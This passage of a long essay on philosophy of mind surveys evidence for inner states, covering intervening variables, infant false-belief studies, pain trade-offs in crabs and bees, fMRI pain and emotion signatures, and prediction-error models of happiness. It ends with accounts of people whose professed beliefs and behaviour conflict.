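In the 1990s the psychologist Andrew Whiten suggested another way to recognise an inner state, based on how many causes and effects it connects. Suppose that four things (hours without water, dry food, salt and heat) each affect five aspects of a rat's behaviour: how much it drinks, how fast it presses a lever for water, how far it will walk to get some, how bitter a drink it will accept, and how soon it leaves its food to drink. If each cause acted separately on each effect, there would be 4 × 5 = 20 links, but if they all worked through a single state of thirst, there would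 be only 4 + 5 = 9. Psychologists call a state like this an intervening variable.

Whether positing an inner state reduces the number of links depends on how many causes and effects there are to connect. With two causes and two effects, there are four links with or without the state. With one of each, adding the state turns one link into two. Evans's rat is an example of the second case, since all we know is that a food made it ill and that it avoids the food. At the other extreme, Block's look-up machine has a separate entry for every conversation and no inner states that would shorten the list.

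The philosopher Elliott Sober asked in "Black Box Inference" (1998) when one should postulate an intervening variable, a single internal state that connects stimuli to behaviour. Postulating one is justified only if it leads to predictions that turn out to be true. The shorter diagram it produces is not itself evidence for the state, because a rat's brain could contain 20 separate links between stimuli and behaviour instead.

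In a simple model, each cause i raises thirst by an amount aᵢ, and each effect j increases by bⱼ for every unit of thirst, so that

effect of cause i on behaviour j = aᵢ × bⱼ

If a day without water increases a rat's drinking twice as much as dry food does, it should also have twice the effect on lever-pressing, walking and every other behaviour. An experimenter could measure what all four causes do to drinking, and what one of them does to the other four kinds of behaviour. From these 8 measurements, the model predicts the other 12. Twenty separate links could have any strengths, so 12 correct predictions would be good evidence of a shared state. If salt greatly increased drinking but hardly affected lever-pressing, the model would be wrong, however economical it was.

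The model also predicts that once we know how thirsty a rat is, learning what made it thirsty tells us nothing more about what it will do.

A true prediction still wouldn't show what kind of state it is. All four causes might dry the rat's mouth, and a dry mouth is neither a belief nor a desire. Evans gave an example of useful inner states that are not beliefs. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, and therefore 100 sentences. Someone might understand it through 100 separate dispositions or through 20 states, one for each word. According to Wright, Evans thought there would be strong evidence for the 20 states if people could understand new combinations of familiar words, and if those who stopped understanding one sentence through illness tended to stop understanding others containing the same word. But Evans denied that these states were beliefs, because they only help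 people understand sentences.

### Infants and false beliefs

A child watches a puppet put a ball in a box and leave. Someone moves the ball to a basket before the puppet returns. Most four-year-olds correctly say that the puppet will look in the box, while younger children usually point to the basket. For a long time psychologists took this to mean that younger children do not understand that beliefs can be false.

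In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon gave 15-month-old infants a nonverbal test of false belief. The infants saw a woman put a toy in one of two boxes, and the toy then moved to the other box while she couldn't see it. They looked longer when she reached for the box that held the toy than when she reached for the one where she had left it. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so this suggested that they expected her to act on her false belief. In 2007 Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that two-year-olds looked in advance towards the place where a person with a false belief would search.

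Rakoczy (2012), in *Do infants have a theory of mind?*, accepted that infants respond to what other people have and haven't seen, but not that they have beliefs about beliefs. He thought that looking was too isolated, and too little under voluntary control, to show that they do. Four-year-olds use what they know about other people's beliefs in many kinds of reasoning and action, and begin to attribute beliefs to themselves at about the same time as to others. Infants might have only a subdoxastic state, like the speaker's rule of grammar. If so, psychologists who disagree about whether infants understand beliefs may both be right, because they mean different things by "understand".

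He also asked what infants attribute to the other person. In a study by Kovács and colleagues, what a character had seen affected how long seven-month-olds looked at a scene. Nobody had checked whether the character wanting or hoping for something that wasn't so would have had the same effect. The infants connected some information with the character, but that is not the same as treating it as something the character believes. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill suggested that infants may track a simpler state called registration, which can be incorrect about where an object is but does not combine with other states as freely as a belief does.

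Other psychologists, such as Alan Leslie, think that infants do represent beliefs but that the usual tests make too many other demands on them. Rakoczy replied that a state that plays no part in reasoning or voluntary action does not qualify as a belief. Similarly, he argued, even if certain nerve fibres fire when people are in pain, the same fibres firing in a test tube would not be pain. He warned that distinctions between parts of an information-processing system need not correspond one to one with everyday descriptions of a whole person.

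This argument depends on distinguishing a connection that does not exist yet from one that is blocked. A paralysed woman can't act on her beliefs, but she still has them, and Stich was willing to call a state a belief if there was evidence that some mechanism was blocking access to it. Experimenters can sometimes test for a block, as with the heavily trained rats, whose old sensitivity returned when the block was removed. Researchers can't do anything comparable with infants, but they can look for other ways infants use the same information. Rakoczy mentioned two early studies in which infants seemed to take account of false beliefs when helping or communicating with an adult, and he thought the important question was how far such results would generalise.

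Several laboratories also failed to reproduce the findings on where children look in advance, and the ManyBabies consortium organised a large joint study of toddlers and adults. Participants watched an animated chase in which the pursuer either saw or did not see where the other character hid. The study therefore tested whether participants distinguish knowledge from ignorance, which is easier than distinguishing true from false belief. A child could pass by noticing whether the pursuer had seen the hiding place, without understanding that a person can be wrong.

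### What a crab or a bee will give up

Many animals pull away from heat or electric shocks, and a simple reflex could explain that. Researchers interested in pain therefore test whether the response depends on what the animal would lose by responding. In 2009 Mirjam Appel and Robert Elwood gave hermit crabs small shocks inside their shells. Crabs left their shells more readily when the shells were of a kind they liked less. Elwood and Barry Magee later found that crabs were also less likely to leave when they could smell a predator.

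In 2022, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues gave bumblebees a choice between feeders heated to 55°C, which held a 40% sugar solution, and unheated feeders, which held solutions of between 10% and 40%. When both kinds were equally sweet, the bees tended to avoid the hot ones. The weaker the solution in the unheated feeders, the more the bees fed from the hot ones. The bees told the feeders apart by colours they had learned, so the choice involved their brains and was not just a change in how strongly their nerve endings reacted to heat.

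A simple rule would produce this pattern. Let h be the amount of extra sugar, in percentage points, that makes up for the heat. A bee then chooses the hot feeder when

40 − h > sugar in the unheated feeder

If h were 15, for example, a bee would choose the hot feeder over a 10% or 20% solution but not over a 30% one. Real bees are less consistent, so their preference shifts gradually. The bee can weigh avoiding the heat against getting food, much as Ruth weighed the nuisance of an umbrella against the chance of getting wet.

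This is good evidence against a fixed reflex, but a machine with a thermometer, a sugar meter and a subtraction circuit could follow the same rule. The case for pain would be stronger if one value of h also predicted how far bees would fly or how much danger they would risk to avoid the heat, because h would then serve many purposes, as Evans required of a belief. The crab results are a small step in this direction, since both shell quality and the smell of a predator affected whether the crabs left. Someone who thinks of pain as a feeling could accept all these results and still doubt that a crab or a bee feels anything, and whether "pain" names a single kind of state is a further question.

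## Matching pain and emotion to brain states and computed quantities, 1978–2026

A bee that tolerates heat for extra sugar gives some evidence of pain, but how much depends on what we take pain to be. Dennett (1978), in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, argued that no single state can meet all the requirements of our everyday concept of pain. He imagined building a robot for a sceptic who says that its groans, reports and avoidance are only side effects of pain. To find out what else the robot would need, he drew a diagram of what scientists then knew about human pain and filled the gaps with guesses.

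1. Nerve endings that respond to damage send signals along two kinds of fibre. C-fibres mostly carry slow, aching pain, and A-fibres carry sharp, stabbing pain.
2. The signals reach a gate in the spinal cord, which Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall had proposed in 1965. Activity in the A-fibres partly closes the gate to signals from the C-fibres, which would explain why rubbing a bruise helps.
3. The route then divides. An older path through the limbic system makes pain unpleasant, while a newer one through the thalamus to the cortex works out where the pain is and what it is like.
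4. A filter on the newer path turns signals up or down according to what the person is attending to, so a good film can relieve a toothache.
5. The results affect belief, desire, memory, speech and movement. They also interfere with reasoning, since it is hard to think clearly in pain.

Drugs can separate these parts. Aspirin acts mainly where the damage is, and people who take it say the pain has lessened. People who receive morphine after a pain has started commonly say the pain is as intense as ever but they no longer mind it. If they receive morphine before the pain starts, they say they feel no pain at all. Dennett suggested that morphine acts mostly on the older path. On his account, once signals from that path have led the cortex to classify something as pain, blocking them does not quickly undo the classification.

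In the 1940s some doctors mistook curare, which paralyses the muscles, for an anaesthetic and used it in major surgery. The patients lay still but later complained of being awake and in agony. The doctors did not believe them, perhaps because most of the patients were small children, until a colleague took the drug himself and confirmed their account. Dennett asked how we know that ordinary anaesthetics don't just paralyse people and wipe their memories. Patients' behaviour could not settle this, so he looked at what the drugs do in the brain. General anaesthetics all suppress the reticular formation, which arouses the cortex, so signals from the wound reach the cortex but die out there. This is reassuring if pain requires the cortex to finish analysing the signals, as the effects of attention and morphine suggest.

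No box in Dennett's diagram is labelled "pain". One could be added between the analysis of the signals and their effects, but if it only passed signals on, the diagram would already include its function. If it were supposed to contain the awfulness of pain, it is hard to say what would go inside. Dennett suggested two little men, one of whom beats the other with chains when a light goes on, and pointed out that the pain would then belong to the man being beaten.

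### Demands that conflict

Dennett thought that the trouble lay in the concept. Two things that many people believe about pain lead to a contradiction:

1. Anyone who believes she is in pain is in pain.
2. Pain is always awful.
3. So anyone who believes she is in pain is undergoing something awful.
4. But some patients on morphine believe they are in pain and are not undergoing anything awful.

One could keep the first two claims by saying that these patients don't really believe they are in pain. Dennett granted that this position was defensible. However, it would require a man with a toothache to say that he is in pain if he believes he is, but that he can't be sure he believes it.

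Ordinary speech contains a similar conflict. We say that some drugs stop pain and that others make people insensible to it, and the second phrase suggests that the pain is still there, unfelt. Dennett concluded that no theory could accommodate everything people want to say about pain, so neither a robot nor a human being could satisfy such a theory. But he thought it outrageous to infer that nobody has ever been in pain. He proposed giving up every supposedly essential feature of pain. "Pain" could then refer to whatever kind of brain state normally produces the usual effects, if scientists ever find one.

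Words often survive such revision. "Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", but when physicists split atoms, they concluded that atoms have parts, not that atoms don't exist. Someone who decides that pain is *nearly* always awful is still talking about pain, and Lewis would allow this, since he requires only that most of the platitudes be true. The reply also casts doubt on the charge of incoherence. The four steps produce a contradiction only if people think the first two claims have no exceptions, yet we have little trouble understanding a patient who says his pain has stopped bothering him.

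Dennett recognised a harder problem. Most people firmly believe that whether someone is in pain is a plain fact, not a matter for theorists to decide. That belief is harder to defend if one sensible revision implies that the morphine patient is in pain and another implies that he isn't. Dennett recommended giving it up, but someone who thinks of pain as a particular feeling will be reluctant to.

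### A brain pattern for pain

Dennett's proposal requires a brain state that normally goes with pain. Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, looked for one with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates activity in different parts of the brain from changes in the blood. They applied heat to the forearms of 20 people at four intensities, and the participants rated how much it hurt. A computer then learned a weight for each small cube of tissue in a set of brain regions that earlier studies had linked to pain. To apply the result to a new scan, one multiplies the activity *a* in each cube by its weight *w* and adds everything up:

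signature response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + ... + wₙaₙ

When the researchers left one person out of the training and predicted that person's ratings, the predictions were off by about one point on a nine-point scale. They then tested the signature on 94 other people. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cases in the first condition with a signature response above a threshold, and specificity is the share in the second condition with a response below it. In the forced choice, the computer compared two scans of the same person and picked the one with the higher response.

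| Comparison | People | Sensitivity | Specificity | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painful heat or harmless warmth | 33 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Painful heat or a photograph of an ex-partner | 40 | 85% | 73% | 95% |
| A photograph of an ex-partner or of a friend | 40 | 27% | 88% | 56% |
| Painful heat before or during an opioid drug | 21 | 86% | 62% | 76% |

The 40 people who looked at photographs had all been through a recent breakup and still felt rejected. People also call this feeling pain, and it activates many of the same brain regions as physical pain, but the signature barely distinguished photographs of an ex-partner from photographs of a friend. It therefore mostly separates physical pain from the pain of rejection.

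The errors matter more outside the laboratory. About 34 of the 40 people crossed the threshold during painful heat, and 11 did so while looking at a photograph of the ex-partner, so 76% of the 45 crossings happened during painful heat. If ten people were looking at photographs for every one in painful heat, that figure would fall to about 24%, even though the signature would be just as accurate.

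### No region for fear

Some psychologists, called locationists, expect each basic emotion to have its own brain region or small network. Constructionists think the brain builds emotions from more general processes, such as attention, memory and the use of concepts. In *The brain basis of emotion* (2012), Lindquist, Wager and colleagues tested these views by combining brain-imaging studies from 1990 to 2007 on anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. According to the summary in *The embodied brain*, every region active for one of these emotions was also active for at least one other.

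For example, activity in the anterior insula, which has a reputation as the seat of disgust, also increased in 27% of the studies of sadness, according to *Four criteria for localizing emotions to specific brain regions*, a note on the website of the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*. The region is also often active when people smell, taste, talk or feel pain.

A region can be consistently active during an emotion without being specific to it. Suppose that a region is active in 60% of studies of fear and in 30% of studies of each of the other four emotions. If the five are equally common, the probability that a study in which the region was active was about fear is only

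60 ÷ (60 + 4 × 30) = 33%

The *Lindquist et al Supplementary Materials* report that several earlier reviews had found the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, to be consistently more active in studies of fear, but that little of the evidence showed this was specific to fear.

A pattern of activity across several regions can still be specific to one emotion. If fear activated regions A and B, disgust A and C, and sadness B and C, no region would belong to one emotion, but a researcher could always identify the emotion from the two active regions. Real patterns are far less tidy, but Wager, Barrett and colleagues found something similar in a later analysis in 2015. They applied a statistical model of activity across the whole brain, described in *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* (2017), to 148 studies. They correctly identified which of the five emotions each study was about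 in 66% of cases, where guessing would have been right in 20%.

Luke Chang, Wager and their collaborators found a pattern of brain activity that predicts how bad people feel when they look at distressing photographs. Weaver (2015), in *Brain Signature Predicts Negative Emotion in Individuals*, reports that the pattern spans several widely distributed networks.

There is good evidence against a single brain region for each emotion, but locationists don't need one. *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation* (2025) still presents locationism and constructionism as the two main schools, but its definition of locationism allows for networks of several regions. The remaining dispute is whether any such network is dedicated to one emotion. Gündem, Potočnik and colleagues (2022) sided with the constructionists in *The neurobiological basis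 of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory*, arguing that different emotions share a common basis in the brain.

### Why a pattern need not be the state

A computer can sort examples into categories using any reliable difference between them. If most studies of disgust used photographs and most studies of sadness used music, it could separate the two by activity in the parts of the brain that handle vision and hearing, without detecting anything specific to either emotion. A pattern derived from many studies is also a statistical summary, and Barrett has argued that it need not occur in full in any single episode of fear, just as no family need have the average number of children.

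Wager and colleagues tested their pain signature against warmth, anticipation and rejection, which ruled out some other explanations of what it responds to. But it also distinguished strong, harmless warmth from mild warmth, so it probably partly measures the strength of the heat. In *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature against breathlessness*, Harrison, Hayen and colleagues (2021) found that it responded when people struggled to breathe through a resistance, when they expected to, and even when they performed a simple finger movement.

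A signature can also miss changes in pain. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* (2015) describes the signature as a marker for one component of pain, and distinguishes the brain systems through which heat affects pain from those through which people regulate it themselves. It also points out that ratings of pain intensity and unpleasantness usually correlate above 0.9, and that the original studies did not separate the two. The fall in the signature under an opioid drug therefore doesn't settle Dennett's question, because the participants might have felt less pain, minded it less, or both.

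A single brain signature also does not cover all the signs of pain. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* (2024) found that existing signatures could not predict how people's faces respond to painful heat. The researchers then trained a new pattern on facial expressions, and it had little or no overlap with the existing ones. Putnam's imagined super-spartans can be in agony without wincing, so what controls a wince may well differ from what makes something hurt, and the result need not mean that there are two kinds of pain. But a scientist who wants *the* brain state for pain has to choose which sign of pain to train on.

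Brain signatures of pain would be most useful for people who can't rate their own pain. Duff, Moultrie and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures*, adapted adult signatures to newborn babies. The brain pattern is evidence of a newborn's pain only because of what accompanies it in other people, as with Lewis's madman. The method also relies on a newborn's brain working like an adult's in the relevant respects.

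### An equation for happiness

Other researchers have tried to match feelings to a quantity that the brain computes, which a machine could compute too. The leading candidate is reward prediction error:

reward prediction error = reward received − reward expected

Someone who receives £5 has a prediction error of +£3 if she expected £2, and −£3 if she expected £8. Programs that learn by trial and error use these differences to correct their predictions.

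Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, used the idea to predict how happy people said they were. According to the Max Planck Society's *Equation to predict happiness*, 26 people in a laboratory made choices that won or lost them money, and repeatedly answered the question "how happy are you right now?" Each choice was between a safe amount and a gamble. The equation for happiness after trial *t* is

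Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲCRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲEVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲRPEⱼ

Each sum covers every trial *j* up to the latest. CR is a safe reward that the person chose, EV is the average value of a gamble that she chose, and RPE is the prediction error when she learned the result. The number w₀ is her baseline mood, and the other weights measure how much each kind of event affects her. The forgetting factor γ is between 0 and 1, so older events count for less.

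Suppose that a player has a baseline of 50, with w₁ = 4, w₂ = 4, w₃ = 6 and γ = 0.5. On the first trial she takes a safe £1. On the second, she accepts an even chance of £4 or nothing, worth £2 on average, and loses. Her prediction error is 0 − 2 = −2, so her happiness is

50 + 4 × (0.5 × 1) + 4 × 2 + 6 × (−2) = 48

If she had won, it would have been 72. If she had lost a gamble on £1 instead, it would have been 51. She gets nothing from the second trial after either loss, but she feels worse when she had more to hope for.

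The researchers found that recent expectations and prediction errors explained people's happiness ratings, while current earnings did not. They tested the equation on 18,420 people who played a similar game on their phones, and it still predicted their ratings, even though these players won only points. FORRT's atlas of replications lists a preregistered replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues in 2021, which mostly confirmed the results. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* reports that happiness was also predicted by activity in the ventral striatum, a region that seems to receive signals about prediction errors. It also reports that a drug that raises dopamine amplified the effect of the errors.

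In some tasks, equations that predict ratings better than chance still leave most of the variation unexplained. *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* fitted a simpler equation, containing only a baseline and past rewards, to each participant in another experiment. On average, it accounted for 26% of the variation in a person's ratings. The average forgetting factor was 0.40, so a reward from three trials earlier had 0.4³, or about 6%, of the influence of the latest one.

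### Can a machine be happy in this way?

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, went further and defined happiness as a kind of prediction error. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns which actions bring it the most reward, where a reward is just a number. At each step it has an estimate V of the reward still to come. When it receives a reward *r* and moves from an old situation to a new one,

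happiness = r + γV(new) − V(old)

Here γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. An agent might expect 10 units of reward, then receive 2 and expect 9 more. If we ignore the discount, its happiness is 2 + 9 − 10 = 1, because it is doing slightly better than it expected.

Daswani and Leike showed that an agent with perfect knowledge of its world has an expected happiness of zero. It can still have good or bad luck, but its estimates are right on average, so the errors cancel out. Daswani and Leike identified pleasure with the reward itself, so such an agent could have a great deal of pleasure and, on average, no happiness. This fits the everyday thought that people get used to good fortune, but it fits less well with the thought that someone can be happily married for 40 years without constant surprises.

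They also wanted the happiness of different agents to be comparable. But if every reward is multiplied by 100, an agent can make exactly the same choices while all its prediction errors become 100 times as large. Comparing the happiness of two agents therefore requires choosing a scale, and nothing in their behaviour determines which scale to choose.

Block's complaint about overly loose functional definitions also applies here. A program of a few lines that learns noughts and crosses computes prediction errors, so if meeting the definition is enough for happiness, the program is happy whenever a game goes better than predicted. Daswani and Leike said they based their definition on common-sense intuitions because such agents could not yet speak. But by common sense, happiness also affects what someone notices, remembers and wants to do next, and a noughts-and-crosses program shows none of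 these effects.

The human evidence doesn't support an identity either. Prediction error is only one of several terms in Rutledge and colleagues' equation. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (2020), Blain and Rutledge separated the size of a reward from its probability in a task where people had to learn the probabilities. Suppose a player thinks she has a 25% chance of winning 80 points, and wins. Her reward prediction error is 80 − 20 = 60. If the prize were 8 points, it would be 8 − 2 = 6. Her error about the *probability* of winning is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 in both cases. They found that happiness followed the error about probability, not the error about reward. The earlier gambles had fixed odds and players had nothing to learn about them, so the quantity that goes with happiness may depend on the task.

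The equation also rests on many assumptions. *Between Pleasure and Contentment* distinguishes how happy people feel right now from how happy they are with their lives overall, and Rutledge and colleagues asked only about the first. The baseline w₀ stands for whatever makes one person more cheerful than another before the game begins. It may matter most in practice, and *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* (2024) focused on it when studying depression. People are also happy *about* things, such as a win or a friend's recovery, and two people with the same score may be happy about different things.

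### Changing the categories to fit the brain

If everyday categories don't match what scientists find in the brain, scientists could change the categories, for example by splitting them. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux proposed in 2014 that "fear" should mean only the conscious feeling, and that the circuits that make a rat freeze should have a different name. Researchers could likewise report intensity and unpleasantness separately instead of asking whether the morphine patient is in pain. Constructionists suggest a more thorough change. Neuroscientists would study the general operations that combine to produce emotions, and "fear" and "anger" would be names for some of the results.

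In 2022, Jolien Francken, Marc Slors and Carl Craver described a difficulty for all such proposals. To find the mechanism behind a mental capacity, scientists need tasks that use that capacity. To decide whether two tasks use the same capacity, they often check whether the tasks use the same mechanism. But any two mechanisms differ in some details, so scientists must decide which differences matter and which parts belong to the mechanism rather than the background. These decisions depend on what capacity the mechanism is supposed to explain, so the reasoning is circular.

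Physical pain and social pain, such as heartbreak, activate largely the same brain regions, but their fine-grained activity patterns mostly differ. Whether brain activity shows that heartbreak is really pain therefore depends on which of these we compare. To choose, we need to know how much detail matters to pain, and that depends partly on whether we already count heartbreak as pain.

This circularity doesn't have to stop progress. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with what felt hot and cold, and later used thermometers to correct their feelings, such as the impression that well water is warmer in winter than in summer. They could do this because different thermometers mostly agreed with one another, and because temperature appeared in laws about gases and melting ice. Similarly, a revised category of pain would be justified if it helped doctors predict which drug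 will help a patient, or what the patient will avoid and remember. One category might give better predictions for some purposes, and two for others.

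## People whose words and actions disagree, 2001–2025

A belief, like the morphine patient's pain, can have some of its usual features and lack others. *In Between* (2001), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, argues that it often isn't quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that they don't. In one of his cases, a woman slowly loses the ability to recall and recognise a man's name over her lifetime, and there is no obvious day on which she stops believing that it was his name.

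In other cases, people sincerely say one thing and behave as if the opposite were true. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), Schwitzgebel describes Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will close for a month. He realises at once that he needs another route, but the next two mornings he drives towards the bridge anyway. He also persuades his spouse to collect the dry cleaning, forgetting that his new route goes past the shop.

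Juliet, a white American philosophy professor, has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. But on the first day of term, the Black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a Black student says something clever than when a white student does, and this affects her grading. She may know this about herself and try to correct it.

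The philosopher Tamar Gendler's best-known example, from 2008, is a visitor who trembles when stepping onto a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, despite knowing that it is safe.

### Four accounts of Juliet

Schwitzgebel is a dispositionalist, and he thinks Juliet has only some of the dispositions of someone who believes in racial equality. He compares her to a computer that is stable except just after a print job. It is stable enough for a child who wants to play games on a plane, but not for a friend who needs to print a dissertation. Similarly, "she believes the races are equal" is a good answer if we want to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, but a bad one for a Black student deciding whether to take her class. A careful answer describes how she acts and reacts in each kind of situation.

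Some missing behaviour doesn't count against a belief. Ryle's skater may think the ice is thin and fail to warn the others because he would enjoy seeing them fall in. Juliet has no such excuse for her reactions. Schwitzgebel admits he has no exact rule for which excuses to accept, but if every excuse counted, we could attribute any belief to anyone.

Gendler says that Juliet simply believes the races are equal, and that her reactions come from an "alief", an automatic or habitual way of responding that is separate from belief. Gendler's main argument is that beliefs change in response to evidence, while aliefs change with habit. Juliet would presumably revise her stated view if the evidence changed, but her reactions persist despite the evidence she already has.

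Schwitzgebel thinks this exaggerates the difference. When he learned that "LOL" meant "laughing out loud" and not "lots of love", his automatic response to it changed too. Juliet's stated view may also be less open to evidence than it seems, because it is tied to her politics. Owens (2014) argues that everyday mental terms already describe a person's whole set of dispositions well enough, so we don't need a new term such as "alief".

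On a third account, Juliet believes both that the races are equally intelligent and that they are not. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that she stores a separate representation of each claim and that each affects what she does. Schwitzgebel objects that "she believes both" is confusing until we say in which respects she acts on each belief, and that it adds nothing once we have. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that it adds a claim about how her mind works, which may be true or false.

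People can also hold inconsistent beliefs because their minds are divided into fragments. In 1982 Lewis wrote that he used to believe three things about Princeton: that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the street and the railway were roughly parallel. Any two of these imply that the third is false. If he used different ones on different occasions, he could go for years without noticing the inconsistency. On this account, one fragment guides Juliet when she argues about equality and another guides her when she looks round a classroom.

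A fragmented mind need not contain inner sentences, and Lewis didn't think it had to. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do combine fragmentation with inner sentences, because separate stores would explain how contradictory records can persist in one mind.

Suppose Juliet is marking a Black student's essay on racial equality. She agrees with its conclusion but gives it a lower mark than it deserves.

| Account | What Juliet believes about racial equality | Why she undervalues the essay |
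|---|---|---|
| In-between belief | She neither quite believes in it nor quite fails to | She has only some of an egalitarian's dispositions |
| Alief | She believes in it | Her racist alief affects her impression of the essay |
| Contradictory records | She believes in it and also believes the opposite | The record of the racist belief affects her marking |
| Fragments | It depends on which fragment is guiding her | One fragment guides her view of the conclusion, another her view of the student's work |

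In the essay, Juliet acts on both beliefs at once, which is a problem for the view that she switches from one to the other. Schwitzgebel also asks what someone who holds this view would say Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. A fragment theorist can reply that several fragments may be active together and control different things, and that a fragment still exists when it is idle. But fragments like these look much more like contradictory records.

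Ben's case is easier to test than Juliet's. If a note on the steering wheel reliably gets him to go the right way, he had probably stored the information and failed to retrieve it. A reminder isn't enough for Juliet, because she can react in a way that conflicts with equality even while she is thinking about it.

### What indirect tests predict

Juliet is imaginary, but psychologists have looked for people like her with tests that don't rely on what participants say about themselves. In the Implicit Association Test, participants use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. In one part of the test, white faces share a key with pleasant words, and in another, Black faces do. Someone who is faster with the first pairing is scored as preferring white people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias*, research of this kind was influenced by theories of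 implicit memory, in which past experiences affect people who don't recall them.

Schwitzgebel cites a study by Ashby Plant and colleagues, who claimed that bias on this test fell dramatically when people saw a lot of Barack Obama's presidential campaign. He takes this as a sign that automatic reactions do respond to evidence. But Gendler could say that months of favourable news coverage changed people's habits of association without their treating any of it as evidence.

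If the test reveals something like Juliet's hidden attitude, scores should predict how people treat others, but they do so only weakly. In 2009 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues combined many studies and found a modest average correlation between scores and people's behaviour and judgements. Frederick Oswald and colleagues found a smaller correlation for race and ethnicity in 2013. In 2019 a larger analysis by Benedek Kurdi and colleagues also found a small average correlation, with wide variation between studies.

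A small correlation says little about any one person. If scores and conduct are both normally distributed and have a correlation of *r*, the chance that someone with an above-average score also behaves in an above-average way is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

As an illustration, this is 60% when *r* is 0.3 and 53% when *r* is 0.1. A coin toss would give 50%.

The fall in the correlations doesn't affect the philosophical question about Juliet, because Schwitzgebel described her by her grading, her surprise and her hiring decisions, never by a test score. It does make it much harder to infer that a real person is like Juliet from her slowness in sorting some faces. That would be atomistic attribution from one odd kind of response. The fall is also a difficulty for the view that a single alief or stored belief produces both the slow sorting and the unfair marks, since we would then expect a stronger correlation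 between them. Noisy measurement could hide part of the connection, because a person's score often changes between sittings and one decision is a poor sample of someone's conduct.

### Do psychologists need stored beliefs?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum base their case for stored beliefs more on experiments than on examples like Juliet. In one experiment, some people had to sort a pack of cards into a pile of spades and clubs, and others into a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. Both instructions describe the same 26 cards, but people were slower and made more mistakes with the second. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute this to the form of the representations, since someone who sees a spade has to convert "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before she can match it to her belief about the task.

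A dispositionalist can correctly say that one group was disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly, but this doesn't explain why the groups differed.

They also propose using response speed to find out which beliefs someone has stored. A person who has stored "there are eight planets" should confirm it faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets", which she has to infer. They add that speed alone can mislead, since recalling an old password may take longer than working out whether there are more atoms in the universe than presidents called Bush.

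In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel (2023) replies that this picture requires far too much precision. Suppose Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She believes there is beer in the fridge, Lucky Lager in the fridge door, at least three bottles, and so on. If her belief could vary in nine respects, with ten options for each, there would be a billion versions of it. Schwitzgebel thinks it absurd that there should be a fact about exactly which version made her stand up, and he calls this the Problem of Causal Specification.

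Schwitzgebel argues that even if Cynthia instead has one detailed map of the kitchen, she can't use every detail of it at once, so we still need to know which parts she used. It is also unclear which of the map's implications she believes. If the map contains a triangle, it implies that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but she may never have studied geometry.

The two sides disagree less about how minds work than this exchange suggests. Schwitzgebel accepts that brains use representations, and that these may give people their dispositions. He has said he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists could identify the structure that a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school. But he thinks creatures who acted, thought and felt as we do would share our beliefs even if their minds were built very differently. For him, the point of attributing beliefs is to describe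 how people live, and he says in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* that someone who fully believes something must also "walk the walk".

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also concede that any scientifically respectable version of their theory "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription". People can acquire and use stored representations without being aware of them, so psychologists may often find beliefs where common sense would not, and find none where common sense would. The experiments may show that the mind contains stored representations without showing that these match what we ordinarily call beliefs.

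### One dollar or twenty

Their evidence includes an experiment that Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. Participants spent a long time turning knobs, which was extremely boring. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Afterwards, those paid $1 said they liked the task more than those paid $20 did.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the result as follows:

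1. Everyone found the task boring and believed that they had told a lie.
2. Twenty dollars was a good reason to lie, but one dollar wasn't.
3. The people with $1 also believed that they were good people, and this conflicted with having lied for almost nothing.
4. The conflict, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, was unpleasant.
5. They got rid of it by coming to believe that the task had been fun after all, so that they hadn't lied.

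In this explanation, particular beliefs conflict, cause discomfort and then change. A description of how the participants were disposed to behave would leave out all those steps.

In the 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem suggested instead that people may work out what they think by looking at their own behaviour, as an observer would. Someone who praises a task for $20 is probably doing it for the money, but someone who praises it for $1 may well have enjoyed it. His explanation still requires some inference, but no conflict between stored beliefs.

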